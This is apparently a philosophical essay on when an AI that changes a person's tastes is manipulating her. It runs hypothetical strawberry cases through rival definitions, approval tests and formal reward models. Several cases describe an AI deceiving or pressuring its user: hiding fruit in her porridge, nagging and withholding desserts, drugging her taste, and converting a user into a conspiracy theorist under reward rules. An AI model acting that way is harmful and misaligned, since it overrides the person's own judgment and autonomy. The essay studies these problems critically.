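On this account Case 3 is manipulation, because the AI hides the fruit to make her like it, not to show her anything. The nagging in Case 4 is manipulation for the same reason. Withholding desserts is different, because it gives her a real reason to eat strawberries, as a robber's threat gives his victim a real reason to hand over the money. Klenk's test needs a separate account of coercion to cover this. Case 6 is manipulation if the AI picks its sentences only because they will win her agreement.

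However, even an indifferent AI can influence a person in a reason-sensitive way, meaning that the influence would have failed if the reasons offered had been bad or false. This can happen when the person is listening carefully enough to refuse bad reasons.

Klenk's account seems to count too much as manipulation. A host who makes small talk to relax a nervous guest is not revealing reasons for anything, and neither is a candidate who buys a suit. One reply is that these people are manipulating but doing nothing wrong. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation in general is not even typically bad, because so much of it eases awkwardness between people. The drawback of this reply is that classifying Case 6 as manipulation then does much less to settle whether the AI should have done it.

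### Influence that leaves too little room for reflection

Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. It need not be hidden, so his account avoids the problem with the cigarette warnings. A scale is also realistic. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon gives its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. The patients still deliberate, but they don't fully scrutinize how the framing affects them.

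Cases 3 and 5 are at the far end of this scale. Case 4 is somewhere in the middle, because she can think about whether to give in, but only while the AI nags her. Case 6 seems to pass, since the AI wins her over by getting her to reflect.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how much reflection is sufficient. A person who picks up the apple at eye level in a cafeteria barely reflects, yet it seems harsh to say that the manager who put it there manipulated her. Sunstein can reply that trivial choices need little reflection, in which case an AI would have more latitude to influence which fruit someone buys than whether they have surgery. He also wants a test for practical use. In a 2025 book, he proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is good enough for deciding what governments should regulate.

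Some defenders of nudges say that the cafeteria manager cannot be manipulating anyone, because some food has to go at eye level. An AI could say the same in Case 6, since it has to mention some fact about strawberries first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a job rival out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the AI's need to choose some sentences does not justify every purpose it might choose them for.

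### Whether an AI can manipulate without intending to

Several of these definitions mention attempts or intentions, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. But people also seem able to manipulate without a clear intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by sending them extravagant gifts. As Manne tells it, this looks manipulative even though Joan never consciously intends it. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only aiming to get someone to do what one wants and being reckless about how, a description that small children often fit.

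Suppose an algorithm tries out many messages about strawberries and keeps the ones after which people eat more of them. It may settle on messages that would be plainly manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether the algorithm itself manipulates. Some hold that manipulation never requires intent, while others hold that it always does, so the algorithm does not manipulate. Some say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". On Klenk's view, the algorithm can manipulate in the full sense, because nothing in its operation shows any concern for reasons. One could also attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

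*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post about recommender systems and generative AI, focuses on whether an influence is non-accidental. This seems the most useful approach here. The algorithm's influence is non-accidental because it keeps a message for its effect on people and would have kept a different one if that had worked better. A slip of the tongue that happens to make someone crave strawberries is an accidental influence.

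*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* defines both rational persuasion and manipulation by what a system's outputs are likely to do, without mentioning intent. Both kinds of output are likely to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive outputs do this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative outputs exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

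The paper then ranks six kinds of mechanism by how likely they are to harm a person's decision-making. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting and threats to withhold benefits, rank highest. Humanlike features, rapport-building and changes to the choice environment are in the middle, and personalisation is lowest. On this ranking, Case 4 is high-risk. Case 6 is mostly personalisation, which the paper treats as harmless in itself and sometimes even as a duty. For example, it is reasonable to tell a hurried traveller that the train is fast and an environmentally minded one that it pollutes less. But an AI that leaves out relevant facts is also cherry-picking, which is in the middle group. The ranking is based on its authors' judgment rather than measurements, and they admit it is not an exact science. It also covers only text, so it does not apply to fruit in porridge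 or to drugs.

### Four things to measure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* breaks the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and asks how researchers could measure each.

Researchers can look for an incentive to influence people by diagramming what the system's actions affect, then checking whether a path leads from an action, through the person's preferences, to the system's training reward. It is often unclear how to draw this diagram for a real system. An incentive by itself is also little evidence of manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, even if it has no incentive to influence anyone.

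The paper uses a deliberately minimal notion of intent to test whether a system reliably acts on an incentive. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One formal definition the paper reviews requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. Checking these conditions usually requires access to the system's internal model of the world, which is hard to find in a language model. A more practical approach is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. In Case 3, researchers could give the AI a simulated user whose tastes never change. If the AI stopped hiding strawberries in her food, that would suggest it had been hiding them to change her tastes.

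Covertness is hard to measure by asking people, because they may misunderstand how the system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead test how well people understand or predict the system's behaviour, but this is only a proxy. The paper still treats covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. A person who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not.

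Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the person with her earlier self is too crude, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers try to estimate how her preferences would have shifted without the system. For a social media feed, though, "without the system" could mean posts in random order or by date, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad. The woman's new taste is a small change and probably a good one, so none of the six cases would count as very harmful unless the measure included harm to her autonomy.

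The paper does not combine the four into a definition. A definition without intent would count a system as a manipulator even if it did something covert and harmful by accident while exploring. Including intent would avoid this, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well.

### The verdicts on the six cases

The table uses the most natural reading of each test. "Yes" means the AI manipulated her, and "no" means it didn't, though it may have wronged her in some other way.

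| Test | Case 1: request | Case 2: open suggestion | Case 3: hidden exposure | Case 4: pressure | Case 5: direct alteration | Case 6: selected argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | No, if applied to her decision | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden and exploits a weakness | No | No | Yes, if ignorance is a weakness | No | Doubtful, even if secret | Depends on what she must know |
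| Makes her fall short of ideals (1996 version) | No | No | Yes, through a false belief | No | Only if she is left with a false belief | Only if it skews her beliefs or attention |
| Indifferent to reasons | No | No | Yes | Yes for the nagging | Yes | Yes, if chosen only to win |
| Too little reflection | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably not |
| Harmful mechanism in the text | No | No | Not covered | Yes, as a threat | Not covered | Mostly no |

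No test classifies Case 1 or Case 2 as manipulation. The tests also give no reason to call Case 5 persuasion, but their results differ on whether it is manipulation, partly because the word is used in different ways. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming most of a person's mind, for instance by direct neurological engineering, and Case 5 is a small-scale version of that. The philosophers discussed here mostly use the word for everyday tactics. If they classify the drug in Case 5 as force, they can condemn it without calling it manipulation.

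The five philosophical tests all count Case 3 as manipulation, but for different reasons. Suppose the woman never thinks about what is in her porridge. She then has no false belief about it, so Noggle's objection no longer applies, but the objection that the AI bypassed her judgment still does. Sophie Gibert would say that we don't need a test for manipulation here. She argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and a right to decide what one eats would cover Case 3.

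The tests disagree about Case 4 because most of them depend on trickery or bypassed reasoning, and the AI uses neither. Philosophers who treat manipulation as pressure would more firmly call it manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could refuse, but it would be awkward, and they place such cases between persuasion and coercion. Whether Case 4 belongs there or counts as force depends on how much pressure coercion requires. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them. Going without dessert is not that bad, so by their standard Case 4 is manipulation. The definition used for the six cases, however, counts removing someone's options as force. By that definition, withholding the desserts is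 force, and only the nagging is left to classify.

The tests give different results for Case 6 because they examine different things. Tests of the woman's reasoning, beliefs or reflection reveal little wrong with them, while Klenk's test examines how the AI chose what to say. Two AIs could give her exactly the same speech, one after looking for the facts that matter most to her decision and the other after looking for the facts most likely to make her agree. On Klenk's account, only the second AI would have manipulated her, and she could not tell which one she had been talking to.

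## Whether the person's own approval settles the matter

In Case 6, the woman cannot tell how the AI chose its sentences, but she can say whether she is glad to like strawberries and whether she minds how she came to like them. One reason to let her answer decide whether the AI acted legitimately is that the tastes are hers, and nobody else has a better claim to judge them. Another is that we would not have to choose among the competing definitions of manipulation.

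Philosophers call a person's approval of a change in her tastes "endorsement". She might give it before the change, after it, or both. Some philosophers ask instead what she would approve of under ideal conditions, such as having all the relevant facts and plenty of time to think. It also matters what she approves of, because she could be pleased with her new taste and still be furious about how the AI changed it.

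### Approval after the change

She likes strawberries at the end of all six cases, and people who enjoy a harmless food seldom wish they didn't. So she would probably approve of her new taste in every case, including Case 5, where the drug produced her satisfaction along with the taste.

Asking her whether she approves of the method works better, at least in Case 3. If someone told her about the porridge, she might go on enjoying strawberries and never trust the AI again. But this test only works if the AI has left her opinions about methods alone, so an AI passes more easily the more thoroughly it alters someone. An AI willing to drug her sense of taste could also give her a drug that makes her not mind being drugged. She would then sincerely approve of both the taste and the method, but only because the drugs had worked.

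The philosopher L. A. Paul gives an example of this in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A person's friends have all become vampires, love it, and urge her to join them. Paul thinks it would be suspect for her to rely only on what they say, because they now have vampire preferences while she still has human ones.

Disapproval afterwards is better evidence than approval. If the woman enjoys strawberries and still wishes the AI had left her alone, the AI's influence probably did not cause her complaint, since it pushed her towards approval. Users' later regret is therefore worth recording, although people also regret choices they made freely and with good information.

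### Approval before the change

Before the AI starts, she can judge the proposed result by tastes it has not altered. Cases 3, 4 and 5 fail because nobody asked her. Case 1 passes easily, and Case 2 passes because she agrees before she tastes anything.

But Case 6 does too. The AI chose its sentences to produce this agreement, so she approved before her tastes changed but after the AI had begun to influence her. Case 1 is the only case in which she wanted the change before the AI mentioned it.

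Paul raises a different problem: people sometimes cannot assess an experience until they have had it. Her example is a breakfast menu in Thailand that offers pineapple or durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive. A traveller who has never eaten durian can't choose by asking which taste she prefers. Descriptions don't help much, and even chefs disagree about durian. This hardly matters for breakfast, and she can try the durian out of curiosity.

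Not knowing what an experience will be like matters more when the experience would also change what a person cares about. Paul's examples are having a first child and, for a person deaf from birth, deciding whether to get a cochlear implant. Someone facing such a choice could rely on statistics about how other people fared, but Paul finds this unsatisfying because it leaves out what the new life would be like for that person. Paul concludes that the best way to choose is to ask whether you want to discover who you will become.

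Critics think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees, so a person may know too little to imagine it fully and still know enough to judge it. Other philosophers separate knowing what an experience is like from estimating how good it would be. The traveller can estimate how good durian would be by finding out how often people with similar tastes enjoy it. These philosophers add that Paul's argument, if it worked, would rule out a rational decision about any new experience, including a first kiss.

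These replies seem right about strawberries, because the woman has already tasted them, she knows what it is like to enjoy other fruit, and the stakes are low. The replies are less convincing when someone is considering a change in what she cares about most. Even if she learned that nine in ten people were satisfied afterwards, she would still have to decide whether she wants to become someone who would be satisfied with that life. So approval beforehand counts for more when the change is small and leaves the person's other standards in place.

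### Approval under ideal reflection

A third proposal is to ask what she would approve of if she were better informed and thought more clearly. The best-known version in AI safety is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes a very advanced AI that would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes to the extent that most people's agreed.

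An idealised version of the woman might reason that strawberries are cheap, healthy and pleasant, and approve of the result in all six cases. Her verdict is useful only if it also covers the method. Even then, someone has to decide how the idealised reflection should proceed.

One difficulty is that no human brain can hold everything an AI knows, so the AI has to choose what to tell her and in what order. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's essay on extrapolated values, discussed below, pointed out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about other people, while a hundred stories of cruelty might make him care less. An AI that picks the material for her reflection is in much the same position as the AI in Case 6. If she knew about such effects, she might keep reflecting until her views were stable, but different starting material could still lead her to different stable views.

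Another difficulty is deciding which conditions count as ideal. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Armstrong note that the usual list (rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time) is a set of preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. The woman could reasonably say that she learns more about what she likes from eating a bowl of strawberries on a hot day than she would from a month of reflection. Ideal reflection therefore depends on her prior approval if she chooses the conditions, or on a designer's opinion of how people ought to think if the designer chooses them.

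### How the taste arose

Approval at any single moment can mislead, so many philosophers also look at how a preference arose. The political theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only preferences matter, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he doesn't want them because he can't have them.

Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. In his account, it happens without the fox's awareness, unlike a Stoic's or Buddhist's deliberate effort to want less. It also makes it harder to choose policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. If preferences adapted completely to whatever was available, every policy would satisfy them equally well.

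Case 4 could produce an adaptive preference without making strawberries taste any better. After weeks without cake, the woman might decide that she never much liked it. Her approval of the new arrangement would be sincere, but it would result from what the AI took away.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the fox. Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that deliberate work on one's character leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. For example, a fox who despises grapes only when he can't reach them, but would prize the same grapes on a lower branch, has no consistent view of grapes.

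In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Colburn argues that adaptive preferences always involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. This undermines her autonomy because she has not decided on the preference for herself. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), he also proposes that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation.

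Colburn's test does not obviously cover Case 3. The woman doesn't know about the strawberries in her porridge, but repeated tasting also works on people who know about it, as in Case 1. The AI's plan does depend on her not knowing, because she would refuse the porridge if she knew. So Case 3 fails Colburn's test only if the explanation of her taste includes the plan as well as the tastings, which seems a fair reading of the test.

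John Christman's account of autonomy uses a different test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided nothing interfered with her ability to reflect. Case 3 fails this test more directly, since she would have pushed the bowl away. The proviso also helps with the drug that makes her not mind, because it interferes with the judgment the test relies on.

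Alfred Mele uses an example of two philosophers to argue that whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she came to have them. One became extremely hard-working through her own choices over many years. The other was more relaxed until brainwashers secretly gave her the same values overnight. No test of their present states of mind could now distinguish them, and they equally approve of how they live. Yet most people would say that only the first is living by values of her own.

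These accounts explain what is wrong with Case 5 even if the woman is delighted with the result. But Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Everyday tastes give this some support. Most people came to like carrots as babies and could not explain how, and nobody thinks the liking is defective. If a bad history does discredit a preference, it may also discredit the woman's original dislike, which could have started when an adult forced her to eat strawberries.

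### Aspiration

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration deals with people who want to acquire a value they don't yet fully understand. Someone may take a music class because she suspects that classical music has something to offer, even though it bores her. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something good.

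Paul tends to treat a transformative choice as a single decision, made without knowing what the outcome will be like. Callard's aspirant instead makes many small decisions and understands a little more each time. Callard argues that this process can be rational throughout, even though the aspirant never fully knows what she is aiming at.

Case 1 could be a modest example of aspiration. The woman has seen friends enjoy strawberries and thinks she is missing something. Her approval is tentative at first and becomes better informed as she tastes more. If she only wanted to stop being awkward at dinner parties, this would be less like aspiration, but there would be nothing wrong with that either.

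### The value change problem

Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her case has three premises:

- Human values are malleable.
- Some changes in values are problematic and others are not.
- AI systems can affect how people's values change, and are becoming more capable of doing so.

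A change in someone's values also changes the standard they would use to judge it, so it is hard to say whether the change is good. Ammann therefore asks how the change came about. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions.

Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep, but his friend loves the music, so he suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively and goes to concerts for several weeks, and gradually comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Daniel's change seems fine but Elsa's does not, and the reason cannot be that loving jazz is wrong.

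Ammann thinks the key difference is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that left her much less able to do any of this.

A third person, Finley, had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system showed Finley a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed. Finley was passive, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But this influence is far milder than what the cult did to Elsa, and Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

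By her criterion, Case 1 resembles Daniel's experience and Case 5 resembles Elsa's. Case 6 is hard to place because the woman can stop whenever she likes, but the AI chose sentences that guarantee she will agree to start.

Readers of the essays raised several objections. One reader imagined a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might approve of crossing both now and after ideal reflection, yet be unable to turn back once she has started. Ammann saw the appeal of this but was wary of relying on an idealised self, since there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would accept. She admitted that her criterion would sometimes block good changes. For example, it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She still preferred to keep it because she thought giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

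The objection seems sound, though limited. Patients agree to operations that a surgeon cannot safely stop halfway, and few people consider this illegitimate. If the woman in Case 5 asked for the drug knowing it was permanent, her inability to change course later would be a reason to take more care beforehand, but not to refuse her outright.

Another reader also thought voluntariness was not enough. Antidepressants can change what people want, and they seem fine if the patient takes them willingly, but the drug might also have an effect that nobody told him about. The reader also imagined a pill that makes someone slightly more like a murderer and comes with a million dollars. A person might take it knowing what it does, and each pill would make him more willing to take the next.

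The reader's more basic objection was that people's fundamental values should never change, and that Ammann describes only changes in their views about how to achieve those values. On this view, strawberries are just a new means to pleasure. The reader conceded that people are not very good at separating their fundamental values from the rest. Even if they were, an AI could still change the less fundamental ones in a wrongful way. The woman in Case 3 has a complaint even if pleasure was all she ever wanted from food.

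Ammann describes her proposal as a starting point. She accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and that self-determination does not explain everything that matters. She wants to test the idea on parenting and education, which will be difficult cases for it. The toddlers in the vegetable trials did not choose to start liking vegetables, yet their parents were not indoctrinating them as a cult would.

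She also argues that blocking a legitimate change can be wrong. A society that kept people from pursuing new interests would be authoritarian even if it satisfied everyone's existing preferences. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should protect their ability to change their minds.

The mechanism that concerns her most is value collapse, an idea she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people measure something they care about, they pay more attention to what the measure captures and less to everything else. A school that tracks grade averages may gradually lose sight of curiosity, and then stop noticing the loss. AI could strengthen this effect. A person reading job applications sometimes meets an unusual candidate and realises that the firm needs something it had not thought to ask for. An automated screener will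 pass over that candidate if its criteria do not cover what makes her unusual. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a user's existing values makes him less likely to find new ones.

A person's approval is a poor test of whether an AI has shaped her tastes by withholding options. If a recipe assistant left strawberries off every menu for twenty years, a woman using it would approve of each menu, before and after eating, and never learn what she had missed.

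### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong try to make approval more precise in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They use a person's preference-change preferences and her meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) to distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation.

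Ashton and Franklin (2022) give examples of meta-preferences in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One example is the guilty pleasure, something a person likes but wishes she didn't. Another comes from one of the two researchers, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender could wrong him by changing his tastes against his wishes, but also by keeping him as he is. The second wrong is the individual version of Ammann's second risk.

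One proposal is that a recommender should predict how its suggestions will change a user and get her consent before showing them. Film ratings similarly warn people about a film's content. The recommender could also show her the tastes it has inferred and let her correct them, for example if she watched a few 1970s musicals without coming to like them.

This framework resolves some conflicts between preferences sensibly. Franklin and colleagues say a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to like strawberries would not justify weeks of disgust.

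However, it is less clear whether the preferences about methods that count are the ones a person has or the ones they have reason to have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* draws on existing guidance about nudges to conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their interests and help them reach their goals. Not everyone will have these preferences. Some people enjoy it when a friend gets them to eat something by refusing to say what it is. If people's actual preferences count, permissible change differs from person to person, whereas if the recommended ones count, approval no longer settles the matter and the framework needs a definition of manipulation after all.

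Suppose an AI spends a month persuading the woman that it is prudish to care what is in one's porridge. When it then offers to put secret ingredients in her food, she agrees, and the change in her taste respects all her current preferences about methods. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could target meta-preferences in this way, and say nobody knows how easy it would be. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, so the manipulation may be slower. But checking her preferences about how her meta-preferences change leads to a regress, because the AI could change those too.

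### Starting from the preferences she has now

Armstrong would stop the regress by giving special weight to the preferences a person starts with. He has worked on a method for an AI to infer someone's preferences and meta-preferences and combine them into a utility function, a single rule for scoring outcomes. An obvious goal for such a method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person has revised her preferences until they fit together and she approves of the whole set.

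Armstrong distrusts this goal. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he points out that very simple preferences easily reach equilibrium. Someone who doesn't care what she eats has perfectly consistent tastes in food. Self-consistency also depends only on how a person's values fit together, so they could drift arbitrarily far from where they began before becoming consistent. He wants the result to be both consistent and close to the starting point.

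Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, illustrates the danger with seven imaginary versions of himself. The first wants to be more altruistic, and each version makes the next one care about more things:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
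4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds life hard to define too, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 sees some beauty in everything and therefore values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 notices that living things destroy each other and also destroy valuable rocks. He decides to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

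Each version of Armstrong approves of the next step, but the first would be horrified by the last. Armstrong claims only that this could happen, and he wants his initial values to dominate when they conflict greatly with the later ones. He does not count it in Armstrong 7's favor that its values grew out of his own, because he thinks torture could make him accept any values.

In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined showing an AI this sequence as an example of what not to do. The AI then asks which step is the first forbidden one and what rule forbids it, and both questions are hard to answer. Another reader suggested letting the first and last versions argue, and accepting the final values if the last version convinced the first. Someone then asked whether hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation would count as convincing him. The test therefore depends on the distinction between persuasion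 and manipulation that approval was meant to replace.

Armstrong applies the same reasoning to his real future. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that some of his possible future selves are saints and that enough pressure could turn another into a Nazi. He has to choose which of them to listen to, and his criteria must come at least partly from his present values. But he does not give his present self a veto, because some of his current preferences depend on factual mistakes and others are too vague to survive unchanged.

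However, anchoring makes it harder for people to grow. One commenter observed that a committed racist would never approve of a less racist version of himself, even if he would become that person by learning more and correcting his biases. The commenter suggested a compromise that allows at most two or three steps away from the starting values. Another compared the anchored adult to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and try to prevent it. Anchoring would do the woman very little harm if it kept her from enjoying strawberries, but it could do a great deal of harm to the racist and the people around him.

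Anchoring also requires a starting date. With a new cooking assistant, the obvious date is the day before she installs it. But if an AI has talked to her since childhood, it may already have shaped her preferences by any date we could choose.

A good anchor doesn't guarantee a good method either. Armstrong expects many people to reject any account of their values that a machine gives them, and he has suggested that an AI with a safe account might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The woman in Case 3 could make the same complaint about an AI that had correctly concluded she would be happier if she liked strawberries.

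### What approval is still good for

A person's approval is still evidence, especially if the AI could not easily have produced it. With a tasting plan, for example, the evidence might include whether the person agreed beforehand, could stop, and could go back to their old tastes.

The woman's consent to the plan counts most if she raised the idea herself. If the AI raised it, she should hear the reasons against as well as for, preferably from someone else too. She needs to know how many tastings the plan involves, how weak the evidence is for adults and for fruit, and that she may end up liking strawberries no better. She should also know whether the AI gains anything from her new taste, for example by getting rid of surplus strawberries. If she agrees knowing all this, her consent is good evidence that the plan serves her, though Case 6 shows that it is not conclusive.

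Being able to stop lets her correct a mistake in her original decision. She should be able to end the plan with a word, without argument and without losing other desserts. The AI should also ask her from time to time whether she wants to continue, because people often carry on out of politeness or habit. Her early answers are the most informative, because by the eighth tasting she may already half like strawberries, and her decision to continue would then be partly a result of the plan.

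Stopping the tastings does not restore the old taste, since the gains in the pooled trials lasted after the tastings ended. A liking for strawberries takes very little away from her, though, because she can still choose cherries. Being able to reverse the change also protects her only if she would still want to reverse it. If the drug in Case 5 came with an antidote, she could undo its effect at any time, but she would have no reason to, because she would like strawberries.

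She can partly avoid this problem by writing down, before the first tasting, what would count as the plan going wrong. She might write that she does not want to eat strawberries every day, spend much more on food or ignore a rash. A friend could keep the note and go through it with her two months later. This arrangement is a small-scale version of Armstrong's idea, since she is held to a few limits she set earlier but is otherwise free to enjoy the fruit.

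## Formal models of an AI that can change the preferences it serves

When the woman writes down her limits before the first tasting, she decides which of her preferences will count later. The designer of an AI that maximises a score has to make a similar decision when writing the rule for calculating that score. If she dislikes strawberries in March and likes them in June, the designer has to choose which taste to use in scoring the strawberries she ate in April.

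Most methods assume that a person's tastes never change, which avoids the choice between serving her earlier tastes and her later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption and compare eight scoring rules. They find that each rule either rewards the AI for influence the person may not want or makes the AI too passive.

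### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the AI takes an action. The state and action determine how likely each next state is, and a reward function scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

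In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function can change, and the AI's actions can change it. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current states and the AI's action
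- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each state of the person

The person's state includes anything that affects how she judges an outcome, such as her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define her reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her at that moment. Such methods can't cleanly separate tastes from beliefs, so if the AI told the woman that strawberries were in season, the method might infer a new reward function even though she liked them no more than before.

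In this model, a single event can score differently under each reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best under all of these functions, the AI can follow it. If no policy is, the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

For example, Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100, and he does not want the AI to do it even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would score it at +100, and he would want the AI to win him back if he ever lost interest. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions.

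### Ten weeks of fruit

The strawberry story works the same way. Suppose the AI chooses the woman's fruit for ten weeks. Apples score 5 every week. Strawberries score 0 a week until she comes to like them, which takes three weeks of tasting, and 10 a week after that.

One option is to score each week by the taste she has that week. Strawberries then score 0 for three weeks and 10 a week for the other seven, for a total of 70. Apples score 50 in total, so the AI changes her taste.

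If the AI instead uses her initial taste throughout, strawberries score 0 and apples still score 50. The AI serves apples even if she asked for help learning to like strawberries, because the score doesn't account for her request.

If it uses her final taste, strawberries score 100 against 50 for apples. This counts the first three weeks as a success, even though she disliked the strawberries at the time. If the trial ended after three weeks, strawberries would still score 30 against 15 for apples, although she would not have enjoyed any serving.

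With weekly scoring, the best choice depends on how long the trial lasts. The two fruits tie at 30 after six weeks, and in any longer trial changing her taste gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of models with two reward functions, predictable consequences and no way to reverse the change. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy makes the change over a long enough period.

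Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem, because some kinds of influence work immediately and cause harm later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but later makes readers trust the recommendations less. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

The score of 70 also depends on a point meaning the same to the woman before and after the change. If a week of strawberries, once she liked them, were worth only 7 points on her old scale, the plan would score 49 and the AI would keep serving apples. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are contested. Asking people for their scores doesn't resolve the problem, because the original Bob could exaggerate his objection to stop the AI from converting him, and the converted Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in reply.

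### Eight scoring rules

The table applies all eight rules to the fruit example, on the assumption that without the AI she would eat apples and still dislike strawberries. The last column gives the main weakness that Carroll and colleagues identify in each rule.

| Rule | Taste used for scoring | Strawberries | Apples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one she has each week | 70 | 50 | Rewards influence that pays off later |
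| Final | The one she ends with | 100 | 50 | Gives the AI a free hand to change her |
| Initial | The one she starts with | 0 | 50 | Can hold her to old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the AI | 0 | 50 | Gives no credit for helping her improve |
| Constrained real-time | The one she has each week, but the AI may not alter how her tastes develop | Not allowed | 50 | Often makes the AI passive |
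| Myopic | The one she has now, ignoring later weeks | 0 in week one | 5 in week one | Limits the AI's abilities and still allows quick influence |
| Privileged | One the designer picks | 0 or 100 | 50 | Someone has to decide which taste is right |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Not allowed | 50 | Often makes the AI passive |

Real-time scoring resembles how recommender systems maximise clicks over time. Final scoring resembles how language models are usually trained on human ratings, since people rate an answer after reading it. Both rules can lead an AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Real-time scoring does so whenever the AI plans at least three steps ahead, because over that many steps his later approval outweighs his first objection.

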